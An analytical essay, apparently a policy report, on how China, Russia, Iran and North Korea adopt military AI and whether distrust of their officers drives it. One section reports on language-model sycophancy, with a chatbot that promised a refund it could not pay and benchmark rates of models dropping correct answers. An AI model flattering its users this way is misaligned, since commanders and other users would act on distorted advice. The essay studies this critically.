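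Probasco and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a request referred to soldiers, Chinese civilians or foreigners. The software would also measure loyalty only indirectly. An army has good reason to look for soldiers with gambling debts, because foreign spies can blackmail them more easily, but a general who was planning a coup and didn't gamble would score very well.

Civilian developers have promised something closer to a loyalty test. In July 2022 a Chinese research institute released a video of a kiosk where software monitored a man's reactions while he read Party material. The institute said it would use the system to strengthen Party members' gratitude and obedience to the Party. The video, which was an advertisement, caused a public outcry. It offered no proof that the software could measure what anyone believed.

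Rare disloyalty would be hard to find even with a good test. Suppose an army of two million contains 200 plotters, and software flags 95% of the plotters and 1% of the loyal soldiers. It would flag 190 plotters and almost 20,000 loyal soldiers, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a plotter. Inspectors could not properly investigate them all. They might use the list to choose whom to question first, or to justify removing someone they already disliked.

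Software of this kind is evidence against the substitution claim as much as for it. It reflects distrust of people, but it is meant to let the Party keep using them. If it worked, Xi would have less need to take decisions away from officers, because he would know which ones he could trust to command.

### Other reasons to buy the same systems

Many armies, from countries with very different politics, want software that helps commanders make decisions. Probasco and colleagues cite the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. In *Foreign Affairs*, Bresnick and colleagues note that several Chinese projects closely resemble American ones, including a Pentagon plan to connect sensors, command centres and weapons across all the services. The Pentagon also wants thousands of cheap drones, and nobody attributes this to American presidents' fear of a coup.

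The PLA also has a reason to copy the United States, its main rival. Wang and colleagues found that it regards AI as essential to matching or exceeding American military capabilities by the middle of the century. Given that goal, the PLA would buy decision-support systems even if Xi fully trusted his generals.

The requests that Probasco and colleagues found do little to show whether distrust of officers or only rivalry with the United States drives China's purchases, because either would probably produce them. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst starts out 50% confident that distrust drives the purchases, and that the chance of seeing these requests is 99% if it does and 97% if only rivalry does. Reading the requests should raise the analyst's confidence to just 50.5% (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.97)).

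One difference Bresnick and colleagues identify is China's interest in software that tracks foreign news, predicts social unrest and manipulates an opponent's decisions. This interest may reflect the Party's political habits. It doesn't show that the Party wants to replace its commanders, because company and brigade commanders were never responsible for predicting unrest abroad.

Another objection is that the officers who write for *PLA Daily* insist that the human commander decides. Lim found almost no support for substitution in the newspaper's articles. Xi could impose the change without asking these officers, but Lim thinks an unwilling army is one reason the policy might fail.

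The newspaper has also come closer to the idea than the standard formula suggests. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read the newspaper's articles on military theory from 2023. Some of them expected AI to take over decision-making in three phases:

- It advises commanders, for instance by finding similar wars in history.
- It drafts reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operations from a commander's guidance.
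- It dominates decisions from planning through to combat.

Takagi reports an argument that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders, based partly on its high scores in American examinations. Other contributors in the same sample insisted that humans would always be decisive. Contributors could therefore predict in print that machines would outperform officers. They did not say that the Party should rely on machines because its officers are disloyal, which would have been far more dangerous to publish.

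No public speech or regulation shows Xi making this choice. Such a statement might never appear, since a leader who told his generals that he was replacing their judgment would give them a reason to act against him. This secrecy makes the claim difficult to disprove, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Rivalry, doubts about officers' skill and doubts about their loyalty would all lead the PLA to buy AI, but each should lead it to use the AI in a different way.

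| What outsiders could look for | If the main motive is rivalry | If it is doubt about skill | If it is doubt about loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the best software first | Units likely to fight the United States | New or inexperienced commanders | Bodies close to Xi and units near the capital |
| What happens when a commander rejects its advice | He decides as before | He has to explain why | Beijing learns at once and can overrule him |
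| Who can launch and stop armed drones | The unit | The unit | Beijing, or several people with separate codes |
| What happens to demand as officers gain experience | Little change | It falls | Little change |

A rule on rejecting the software's advice would be especially informative. A commander who can ignore the advice without consequences keeps his authority. If he has to justify every refusal to an inspector, he will probably follow the software even when he thinks it is wrong, and most of the decision will have passed to the machine without any change in the official formula.

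The codes for armed drones would be less conclusive evidence of a fear of disloyalty, because democracies also keep tight central control over their most dangerous weapons, especially nuclear ones. The codes would suggest such a fear only if Chinese practice were stricter than foreign practice for comparable weapons. A rule that disabled drones inside China during a political crisis would be much stronger evidence.

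Researchers could also compare commands that the purge hit hard with commands that it largely spared. Suppose each group issued 100 requests for decision-support software in the year before the purge, and in the following year the first group issued 180 and the second 170. Requests rose steeply in both groups, so the purge can explain at most about ten of the first group's 80 extra requests. If the second group had stayed at 100, the case for substitution would be much stronger. Even then, the researchers would have to check whether the purged commands were buying more because they faced Taiwan, or because newly appointed officers wanted to impress Xi.

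The existing procurement study can't provide this comparison. The requests it covers end in December 2024, more than a year before the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu, and it does not count them by military task because many were too vague. The original documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so anyone checking the motive behind a particular purchase would have to ask the researchers for the source.

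## Flattering models and falsified reports

Software that takes over officers' work helps a ruler only if its output is accurate. Even a system that accepts orders only from the right people and carries them out exactly can give them a false picture of the war. One possible cause is training, which tends to make language models' answers drift towards what the user seems to believe. Another is that officers who fear their superiors send up false reports, which the software treats as facts.

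### Why models agree with their users

Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, defines *sycophancy* as the tendency of AI to align its output with the user's views or preferences even when those views are wrong. CCTV News' *如何避免AI大模型“顺着你说”？* (2026), a report on how to stop AI models from simply agreeing with people, gives an example. A man named Li, from Hebei province, lost 600 yuan after following a chatbot's advice on changing a flight. When he demanded compensation, the chatbot agreed and asked for a payment code to transfer the money. No money arrived, and when he complained again, the chatbot drafted a lawsuit against itself. The Beijing Internet Court confirmed that it had received Li's complaint.

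Much of this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones that scored well. Raters tend to give higher scores to answers that agree with them. Tian Tian, who works on AI safety, told CCTV that current models almost never wrongly answer a clear factual question, such as whether the sun or the moon is closer to the earth. On ambiguous questions, they lean towards the user's preference. This is probably because raters can spot a false answer to a clear question but can't check answers to an ambiguous one, so they reward whichever answer they like.

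Many of a commander's questions are ambiguous. Nobody at headquarters can look up whether the enemy will defend a port or abandon it.

### The army newspaper's warning

On 9 June 2026, the day after the CCTV report, PLA Daily warned that sycophancy is far more dangerous in military work than in daily life. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" to an army that increasingly relies on automated systems. The newspaper blamed training algorithms and human feedback. It argued that flattering software would reinforce a commander's prejudices, enclose him in an information cocoon, and justify choices he had already made by distorting assessments and ignoring alternatives. It listed command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming among the areas at risk, and expected more miscalculations,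 losses and collateral damage.

A model that flatters the commander would undermine the army's usual assurance that a human decides. That assurance depends on the commander's judgement to correct the machine's mistakes. If the machine's advice already reflects his opinion, comparing the two gives him no independent check.

Suppose a general thinks his plan has a 60% chance of working and asks for a second opinion. A good adviser endorses 80% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones, so his endorsement should raise the general's confidence to about 86% (0.48 / 0.56). A sycophantic model might endorse 95% of sound plans and 80% of bad ones, so its endorsement should raise his confidence only to about 64% (0.57 / 0.89). A general who mistakes the model for a good adviser will be about 86% confident when he should be about 64% confident.

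The Asser Institute's summary of Kwik's paper describes how an AI assistant might tell an officer that a target is clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing. The summary also mentions that the Dutch army is developing its own language model for operators in wartime, so democracies face this problem too. An authoritarian army could make it worse by retraining a model on ratings from its own officers. If PLA officers marked down any answer that contradicted their superiors, the model would learn to repeat the superiors' views.

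### How large the effect is

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy by putting mathematical and medical questions to three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then disputing their answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58.2% of cases. In 43.5% of cases, the model replaced a wrong answer with the right one the user had proposed, and in 14.7% it abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Objections that cited a source produced the most changes for the worse. All three models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

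An officer's rank may have less effect on a model's flattery than one would expect. Wang, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave models a user's opinion and varied the expertise the user claimed, from beginner upwards. They also compared opinions in the first person with the same opinions attributed to someone else. Stating an opinion reliably shifted the models' answers, and "I believe" shifted them more than "they believe", but the claimed expertise made almost no difference.

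If military models behave in the same way, a lieutenant's mistaken belief will distort their advice about as much as a general's. Human staff officers would surely defer more to the general. In this respect, a ruler might get slightly better advice from software than from people, provided he doesn't reveal his own opinion when he asks.

### Remedies for flattery

PLA Daily seems to have proposed general remedies. According to *PLA Warns of AI Sycophancy Risks in Military Operations*, a brief account on the university careers website Academic Jobs, the newspaper's article called for changes to algorithms and for institutional safeguards.

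Kwik says more specifically that developers can train a model on conversations in which someone challenges a wrong assumption instead of confirming it, and can penalise the model for agreeing when the user is mistaken. Armies can also teach officers to avoid wording that invites agreement. Researchers are still testing which wordings do this. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), for instance, examines how tag questions, like the "Right?" in its title, affect 106 models.

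Trainers can penalise a model for agreeing with a mistaken user only if they know the user is mistaken. They know this in a war game because the organisers decide where to put the enemy, but in a real campaign they may not find out until the attack has failed. Zheng Xiaolong, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told CCTV that developers who rely on human feedback can reduce sycophancy but probably can't eliminate it.

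The experts in the CCTV report advised people to ask neutral questions and check the answers against other sources. The PLA's shared command would allow a stricter check. The commander could tell the model he believes a bridge will carry the brigade's vehicles, and the commissar could tell it he believes the bridge will collapse. If the model agrees with both men, they should ignore its answers and send an engineer to inspect the bridge.

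### How fear gets into the data

A model that never flatters anyone will still mislead its user if its data are false. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Chinese intelligence officers hesitate to contradict established narratives because they fear the consequences, so Xi may not know how ready his army is. If the army trains planning tools on reports distorted by this fear, China could enter a war over Taiwan with an inflated view of its own strength. The institute names no system trained this way, so this is a warning about what could happen.

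Lim connects the problem to the purges, which other analysts had already predicted would damage reporting. Rob Pierce expected officers who feared visible failure to script their exercises and exaggerate their readiness. Christopher Nye argued that Xi was destroying the army's informal networks and would make decisions using information that did not match reality. Lim adds that the false reports become data for the software that is supposed to make up for poor human judgement. A leader might discount a colonel's boast, but the same claim looks more objective when software displays it as a percentage.

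The argument about incentives is persuasive, but Lim has no figures on how often officers lie or whether they have lied more since the purges. A purge could also remove some habitual liars, but it would improve reporting only if the remaining officers believed they could safely admit a problem.

### What a model learns from false reports

Suppose an army has 200 units, and half of them are unready because they are short of spare parts. Every ready unit reports truthfully, but 30% of the unready ones report that they are ready.

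| Units | Number | Really ready | Report that they are ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| With enough spare parts | 100 | 90 | 93 |
| Short of spare parts | 100 | 30 | 51 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 144 |

A model trained on these reports will estimate that 72% of the units are ready, when the true figure is 60%. In general, if a share *r* of units are ready and a share *f* of the unready ones lie, the estimate will approach *r* + *f*(1 − *r*). Collecting more reports doesn't correct the estimate, because the new ones contain the same proportion of lies.

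The model will also be wrong about why units are unready. A shortage of spare parts actually lowers readiness by 60 percentage points, from 90% to 30%, but the reports show a drop of only 42 points, from 93% to 51%. Software that plans supplies from these reports will undervalue spare parts. It will also overestimate readiness most for the units in the worst condition.

If headquarters knew that 30% of unready units lie, it could correct the overall estimate from 72% to the true 60%: (0.72 − 0.3) / 0.7 = 0.6. But that share changes with the political climate. Suppose a purge removes experienced commanders, and true readiness falls from 60% to 50%. The surviving commanders are more frightened, so half of the unready units now claim to be ready, and the reports show 75% readiness (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). The model's estimate has risen by three points even though the army is weaker. A leader looking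 at the trend would conclude that his purge was working.

Checking the model against the staff's own assessment wouldn't reveal the mistake if the staff relied on the same reports. Surprise inspections would be more useful. If inspectors visited 48 of the 144 units that claimed to be ready in the first case, they would find about eight that weren't, and headquarters could then adjust its estimate. But this would work only if the inspectors, who also have superiors, reported unwelcome findings honestly.

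### The disciplinary rules of 2025

The Chinese leadership knows that units fake their readiness. At the end of 2025 the Central Military Commission issued new disciplinary regulations that, according to Lim, warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". They also warned against incomplete implementation of the Chairman Responsibility System, which suggests that the commission treats fake readiness as a political offence as well as a professional one.

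Harsher punishment for false reports may not make officers honest if they are also punished for telling the truth. If inspectors catch one false report in ten, the expected punishment for lying exceeds the punishment for admitting that a unit is unready only if the penalty for a caught lie is more than ten times as harsh. An army that dismisses officers for being unready can't easily punish lying ten times as harshly. It would do better to catch more lies or to punish officers less for reporting problems.

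The rules might even preserve some old lies. A commander who has exaggerated his unit's readiness for three years can't report the true figure without revealing that the earlier ones were false. Unless the army offers amnesty, his safest choice may be to repair the unit quietly and keep reporting that all is well. The model would learn nothing from the repair, because the reports before and after it would be the same.

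### What *PLA Daily* leaves out

PLA Daily often discusses bad data, and it also discusses false reporting. Lim found about 340 articles between January 2018 and June 2026 that link AI to subjects such as training data and data quality. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, growing much faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole, and another 71 articles appeared in the first half of 2026. The newspaper has warned that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. It has also warned of "high score, low ability", where a model trained on a narrow set of examples does well in evaluations and badly elsewhere.

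The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared 6 times in the army's newspaper in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. Terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 of its articles a year. Part of the recent increase may come from the new disciplinary rules, which the newspaper would be expected to promote.

Well over a hundred articles discuss both AI and data integrity, but none argues that officers who fear a purge may misreport and so spoil the data for military AI. Lim searched for this argument using several combinations of terms, and the matches dealt only with fraud in civilian statistics, enemy tampering or technical flaws. A keyword search could miss an oblique hint, but probably not an article that made the argument openly.

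Lim offers two explanations for this silence. Officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because doing so would blame Xi's own campaign for corrupting the army's information. Or the institution may have failed to see it. Lim says open sources can't settle which explanation is right.

The ban on publishing seems more likely. The people who drafted the disciplinary rules know that units fabricate training results, and the engineers know that a model copies the errors in its data. Someone in such a large army has probably connected these facts, perhaps in a classified journal.

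Lim argues that even an unpublishable problem does harm, because the army can't use its own press to debate it, spread a doctrine for dealing with it or train against it. That is a handicap, but engineers could do some of the work under a neutral name. For example, they could propose comparing "inconsistent manual entries" with fuel records, which would catch some false reports without mentioning fear or the chairman. But officers would still have the same reasons to lie, so they would have an incentive to falsify the fuel records as well.

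### Systems that learn from sensors

Lim applies the argument only to systems that depend on what people report. Decision-support tools are vulnerable when they draw on readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records. Systems for targeting, recognising images or tracking submarines are far less vulnerable because they learn mostly from sensors. A frightened colonel can exaggerate how many of his vehicles work, but he can't change the signal that a drone receives from an enemy radar. These systems are usually safer from flattery too, because a program that only classifies radar signals isn't given a user's opinion to agree with. Flattery can return if a language model summarises the results for a commander.

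The software that leaders would most want as a remedy for weak commanders is therefore the most exposed to false reports. A brigade's drones might find their targets reliably while the plan that sent them was based on fuel, crews and ammunition the brigade didn't have.

Sensors only partly solve the problem. If officers script an exercise so that the "enemy" submarine always takes the expected route, the sonar will record the route accurately, and the model will learn to find submarines that behave as scripted. But sensors can expose some false reports. Vehicles that automatically transmit their engine hours and faults would make it harder for a commander to claim that a broken-down battalion was ready to march.

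Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was seeking some software that would draw on open sources, such as news and social media, instead of staff reports or sensors. PLA officers don't write most of this material, so their fear of a purge doesn't distort it directly, but censorship and deliberate deception can. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence, warns that Chinese counterintelligence could use the technology to produce convincing fakes for Western analysts. The PLA's own software might collect these fakes and treat them as evidence unless the services that plant them identify them to the PLA.

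## Russia, Iran and North Korea

The rulers of Russia, Iran and North Korea also depend on armed forces that could turn against them, and all three countries are building weapons that use AI. The evidence about their thinking differs from the Chinese material. Russia has written at length about human control in papers for the UN. Iranian commanders mostly describe what their drones and boats can do, but the war of 2026 tested how Iran's forces fight when their leaders are dead. North Korean state media report what Kim Jong Un says when he inspects new drones.

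### How the Kremlin balances its armed services

Russian President Vladimir Putin relies on dividing armed force among organisations that report to him separately, since Russia has no ruling party with a committee in every regiment. The defence ministry runs the regular armed forces. The National Guard, which Putin created in 2016 and put under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, deals with internal unrest. The Federal Security Service keeps officers inside the army to look for spies and disloyal soldiers, and the Federal Protective Service has its own troops to guard the president. Putin also revived the army's political directorate in 2018, so commanders have deputies for military-political work. These deputies answer to the commander, whereas a Chinese commissar is his equal.

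Wagner, a state-financed private military company, was another armed force outside the ministry's control. Its head, Yevgeny Prigozhin, fell out with the ministry over ammunition and over an order that his fighters sign contracts with it. On 24 June 2023 his men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent an armoured column towards Moscow. They shot down several military aircraft and came within about 200 kilometres of the city before Prigozhin called off the march under a deal with the president of Belarus. Few regular units either joined him or tried to stop him, much like the armies in Paine's account that stand aside when someone else threatens the ruler.

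After the Wagner mutiny, the Kremlin tightened its hold on people and equipment. The Defense Ministry collected Wagner's heavy weapons, Putin ordered members of volunteer formations to swear an oath to Russia, and a new law let the National Guard have heavy weapons. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. The Kremlin's measures were ordinary coup-proofing, removing one rival force and strengthening another as a counterweight. They don't address what another commander like Prigozhin could do with a few operators and a large fleet of armed drones.

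### Russia's terms for human control

In its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, Russia is more specific than China about who is responsible for a machine. It names "the official who assigns a mission for them and orders their use", and says this official must understand how the system works. Russia says each state may choose its own methods of control, which need not be direct. The methods it lists include limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation, testing the weapon in realistic conditions, training operators and supervising production. A drone that picked its own targets for an hour within a set area could therefore count as under human control.

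The submission also requires that either a human operator or "the upper-level control system" be able to change how a weapon operates or shut it down. The quoted phrase could mean a headquarters or software that supervises other software. If it means software, a person might take no part after ordering the mission. China's papers, by contrast, promise that a human will be able to suspend the weapon. Control from above would suit a ruler who distrusted officers in the field, though the submission doesn't give this as a reason.

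Russia argues that AI weapons can reduce violations of humanitarian law caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, or "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". In context, "attitudes" presumably means the hatred or prejudice that leads some soldiers to kill civilians. But a machine without moral attitudes would also lack the scruples that made General Xu Qinxian refuse his orders in 1989. The passage therefore bears on the substitution claim more directly than anything in China's UN papers. It is still weak evidence that the Kremlin wants machines for their obedience, because Russia presents the lack of such attitudes as a humanitarian advantage and doesn't mention soldiers who refuse orders.

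Russia rejects several terms that Chinese military writers use freely. It considers "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" inappropriate for the UN discussions, on the grounds that they have no basis in law and politicise the debate. By contrast, Sheng and colleagues called in *PLA Daily* for a traceable path from data to decision. The difference may partly reflect the audience. Russian diplomats are resisting standards by which other states could judge Russia, while Russian engineers may still want software they can trace. Russia's own list of control methods begins with "increased reliability and fault tolerance".

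Russia (2026) repeated most of this in a June paper. Russia asked who would decide whether a state's use of AI was "responsible", and by what criteria, and called international summits on the responsible use of military AI "destructive". It also said that international law applies to humans rather than machines, so the way to reduce risk is for states to obey that law.

Russian officials have sounded less cautious at home. In 2020 Vitaly Davydov of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state body that funds military technology, predicted that robots would gradually replace human fighters because they act faster and more precisely. Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said a year later that Russia had begun series production of robots able to fight on their own. Both men were advertising Russian technology, and neither remark establishes what the robots could do. The UN papers are diplomatic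 texts and a poor guide to what officers argue about in Russia's military journals.

### The word "negotiate"

At the Geneva review conference of November 2026, Russia defended its freedom to choose its own controls. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of drafting from the viewpoint of someone who wanted a treaty. The majority began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 and kept weakening it to win over Russia and the United States. By about two in the morning, the majority had reduced this to a request that states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Delegates said in the corridors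 that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that government experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument.

Authoritarian governments did not vote or argue as a bloc. In its summary of the Guardian's report, Bot Mutiny lists China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Germany, France, Britain and Japan were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A regime's concern for loyalty therefore poorly predicts its position on a treaty. Russia's use of drones in a major war probably mattered more to its position.

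### Drones in Ukraine and the new Russian branch

Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), by Gerald Mako, compares Russia's statements with its conduct in Ukraine. Some Russian attack drones trail a fibre-optic cable, so the enemy can't jam the link and the operator can call off an attack until the last moment. This largely solves the problem of a lost signal, but it limits the drones' range and requires an operator for each one. Russian forces have also used these drones to hunt civilians, with operators in full control of the weapons. According to Mako, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in the previous year.

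Mako writes that machine vision helps Russian drones navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander makes the final decision to attack. But in June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is at war with Russia, which may bias its report, but it had recovered the drone's wreckage. Mako's account may therefore be right for most Russian drones but not for the newest ones.

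Russia has gathered its drone units into a separate branch. It announced the plan in December 2024, and Putin confirmed in June 2025 that work was under way, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025). By November 2025 the branch existed and was planning its own military academy. Its commander is Colonel General Denis Lyamin, according to Washington Examiner's *Putin selects commander to lead new drone warfare branch of Russian military*. Illia Pavlenko, a former deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, put Russia's unmanned units at 87,000 people in Militarnyi's *Focus on Drones and Ground Forces* (2026). He said Russia planned to add 96 battalions and 82 companies, among other units, in 2026.

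Parfonov (2026), in *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*, describes a centralised command that oversees development, procurement, training and deployment. Many of the drone units began as irregular groups set up by soldiers and volunteers after the invasion of 2022. Their informal organisation and improvised equipment let them adapt within weeks. The Institute for the Study of War warned in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* that the defence ministry's campaign to bring such units under its control could slow this innovation.

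The best-supported explanation for the campaign is military. An army with tens of thousands of drone operators needs common training, spare parts and radio frequencies. In *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judges the branch "almost certainly" a product of lessons from the war in Ukraine. The Kremlin may also have been reacting to Wagner, the most dangerous of the irregular forces. Wagner had just marched on Moscow, which gave the Kremlin good reason to put drone operators under a general it had chosen. This motive is compatible with the military one, but there is little evidence for it.

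### Iran's parallel armies and 31 commands

Iran has two armies. The regular army defends the country's borders, while the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps defends the political system created after the 1979 revolution. The Guards have their own ground, naval and air units and control the country's ballistic missiles. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* puts the Guards at about 150,000 members and the Basij, the volunteer militia they command, at about a million. Until 2026 the Guards answered only to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei.

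The Guards also prepared to fight without him. After watching Iraq's army collapse during the American invasion of 2003, their planners wanted units that could keep fighting if an enemy destroyed the headquarters in Tehran. According to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'* (2026), Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the Guards from 2007 to 2019, split the command into 31 parts that could function alone. Each province has its own headquarters and chain of command, and a commander who loses contact with Tehran may make his own decisions.

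Before the 2026 war, the Guards delegated further. Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line* quotes the deputy defence minister, Reza Talaeinik, as saying that each figure in the command structure had named successors three ranks down. If a commander and his three successors each had an independent 40% chance of dying, the chance of all four dying would be about 2.6% (0.4⁴). The risk would be much higher if they met in the same building.

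Delegation also raises the chance of a mistake. If each of the 31 commands had a 2% chance on a given day of attacking something the leadership would have spared, the chance that at least one did so would be about 47% (1 − 0.98³¹). The Guards accepted this risk because they trusted their provincial commanders to keep fighting for the regime. China's rulers fear local initiative more, and the PLA's emergency rule gives a commander much less freedom.

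### The test of 2026

On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, the head of the Guards, the defence minister and the chief of staff. Iran still fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and several Gulf states. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that military units were now "independent and somehow isolated" and acting on general instructions they had received in advance.

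The arrangement thus passed its main test, since the Guards kept operating after the leadership was lost. But it did not remove the need for a command network. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the Financial Times (*Military briefing*, 2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some way to communicate. He suggested that missile crews might be using field telephones or messengers.

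It is much less clear whether anyone could restrain the units. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian, a member of the three-man council that had taken over from Khamenei, apologised to neighbouring countries and said the forces should stop attacking them unless attacked. Missiles and drones were still flying towards the Gulf. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) concluded that the political leadership did not fully command the armed forces and that the Guards appeared to be choosing their own targets. The New Arab's *Iran's Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* quotes Pezeshkian as saying that the forces had lost their commanders and "acted on their own authority". He soon softened the apology.

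Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) gives a different account of the attacks. Iran hit the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours, which points to a plan, and Pezeshkian and Araghchi had a diplomatic reason to blame local commanders. But Turkey intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March and Azerbaijan accused Iran of a drone attack on 5 March, and the head of Iran's armed forces denied both. Those incidents look more like errors or local decisions. Planning and local initiative may both have played a part, because officers acting on general instructions are following a plan even when nobody in the capital has chosen the target.

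Rules that engineers load onto a drone before launch are similar to instructions that commanders give their forces in advance. In Iran, the men who had issued such instructions were dead, and Pezeshkian had to change the instructions through a force that had never answered to him. Officers can at least notice that circumstances have changed and recognise a new leader. If a drone accepted a stop order only from the supreme leader's office, nobody could stop it while that office was vacant unless its engineers had planned for a vacancy.

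The war also changed the balance of power between Iran's supreme leader and the Revolutionary Guards. By late April, Iran no longer had a single, undisputed arbiter, according to Reuters' *Iran's Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader's Role* (2026). In July, *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran* (Hilotin, 2026) still found diplomacy and military action in conflict. Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, tried to restore order in August by making six senior appointments in 48 hours (Sharifi, *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*). *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) sees the appointments as strengthening a new group of hardliners. *Iran's new military command and strategic shift toward offensive deterrence* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, stressed "unified command" and "ideological cohesion".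 The regime was repairing its command by choosing reliable people, as Xi usually does.

### What Iranian commanders say about AI

Iranian commanders present AI mainly as a way to build better weapons despite sanctions. Rear Admiral Alireza Tangsiri, as commander of the Guards' navy, said that future naval missions would be impossible without intelligent and autonomous systems, according to IMNA's *Iran Reorients Military Doctrine Toward AI, Unmanned Systems*. In Tasnim's *IRGC Develops AI-Powered Vessels, Submarines*, he described unmanned craft that receive commands, attack a specific target and return to base. A person evidently chooses the target, but the account doesn't cover what the craft does if it loses contact or if the target has moved in among civilian ships.

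In January 2025, Hossein Salami, then head of the Guards, promised that AI would help them attack enemy supply ships while sparing the crews, according to Tabnak's *Iran’s IRGC to use AI in air defense, naval operations* (2025). Like the Russian submission, his promise presents AI's precision as humane, and it leaves open who approves the attack.

In the views it submitted to the UN in 2025, Iran supports the "exclusively peaceful application" of AI, but says that armed forces can also benefit from it peacefully. It prefers binding agreements to voluntary norms and considers it premature to say that existing law applies fully to AI. Russia disagrees on both points. Nothing can be inferred about Iran's thinking from the text's omission of human control of weapons, because the UN had asked for views on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Dehghani (2026), a senior Iranian diplomat in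 Geneva, mentioned AI only briefly in August and was more concerned that developing countries should have access to new technology.

### North Korea

Kim Jong Un has made his interest in AI weapons public. In November 2024 he ordered the mass production of drones that crash into their targets. The following March he watched tests of such drones equipped with AI, and state media quoted him as saying that unmanned systems and AI should have top priority in modernising the armed forces. He repeated the demand at another test in September 2025 and called for more production. State media praised the drones' performance but did not explain which decisions the software made. Ukrainian drones had meanwhile killed many North Korean soldiers fighting for Russia in the Kursk region, which gave Kim a clear military reason to want his own.

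The Korean People's Army is also a party army. Its General Political Bureau runs a network of political officers and Party committees that reaches down to the company, as in China. A commander reportedly needs the political officer's signature on important orders. Outsiders, who rely largely on defectors and South Korean intelligence, describe a separate chain of security officers who watch both the commander and the political officer. The Party also monitors the Bureau itself. In 2017 South Korean intelligence reported that a Party department had inspected the Bureau and punished its director, Hwang Pyong So.

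North Korea has been most explicit about nuclear weapons. A law of September 2022 gives Kim sole command of them. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. It doesn't specify whether "automatically" means that officers would carry out sealed orders or that a technical system would launch the missiles. Kim wants to deter an enemy from killing him, as Iran's planners did, and he has to trust officers or a machine to act after his death.

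### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may release force | How official statements present AI | Machine disobedience in those statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The commander, under Party control | Advice for headquarters and speed at the front | Discussed as malfunction or loss of control |
| Russia | The official who orders the mission | Speed, precision and fewer soldiers at risk | Shutdown and unauthorised access appear as technical safeguards |
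| Iran | Guards commanders, on advance instructions, if Tehran is cut off | Better drones, boats and missiles | Not addressed in the statements above |
| North Korea | Kim, or a prearranged plan if his command is under attack | A priority for modernising weapons | Not addressed in Kim's reported remarks |

Of the three countries, Iran trusts its local officers most, but it gives this trust to the Guards, a force it recruits and indoctrinates for loyalty. This limits the comparison with China, whose ruler might also delegate more freely if he had a second, more ideological army. Iran still shows that a regime can prize loyalty and let officers act on their own, because it fears losing its headquarters more than it fears a mutiny.

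China gives the most attention to AI as an adviser to commanders. The Russian papers also favour AI for processing information, while Iranian and North Korean leaders talk mostly about weapons. This difference may have causes other than different views of officers. A country under sanctions, with limited computing power, can more easily build a drone that recognises ships than software that plans a campaign, and leaders like to be seen with hardware.

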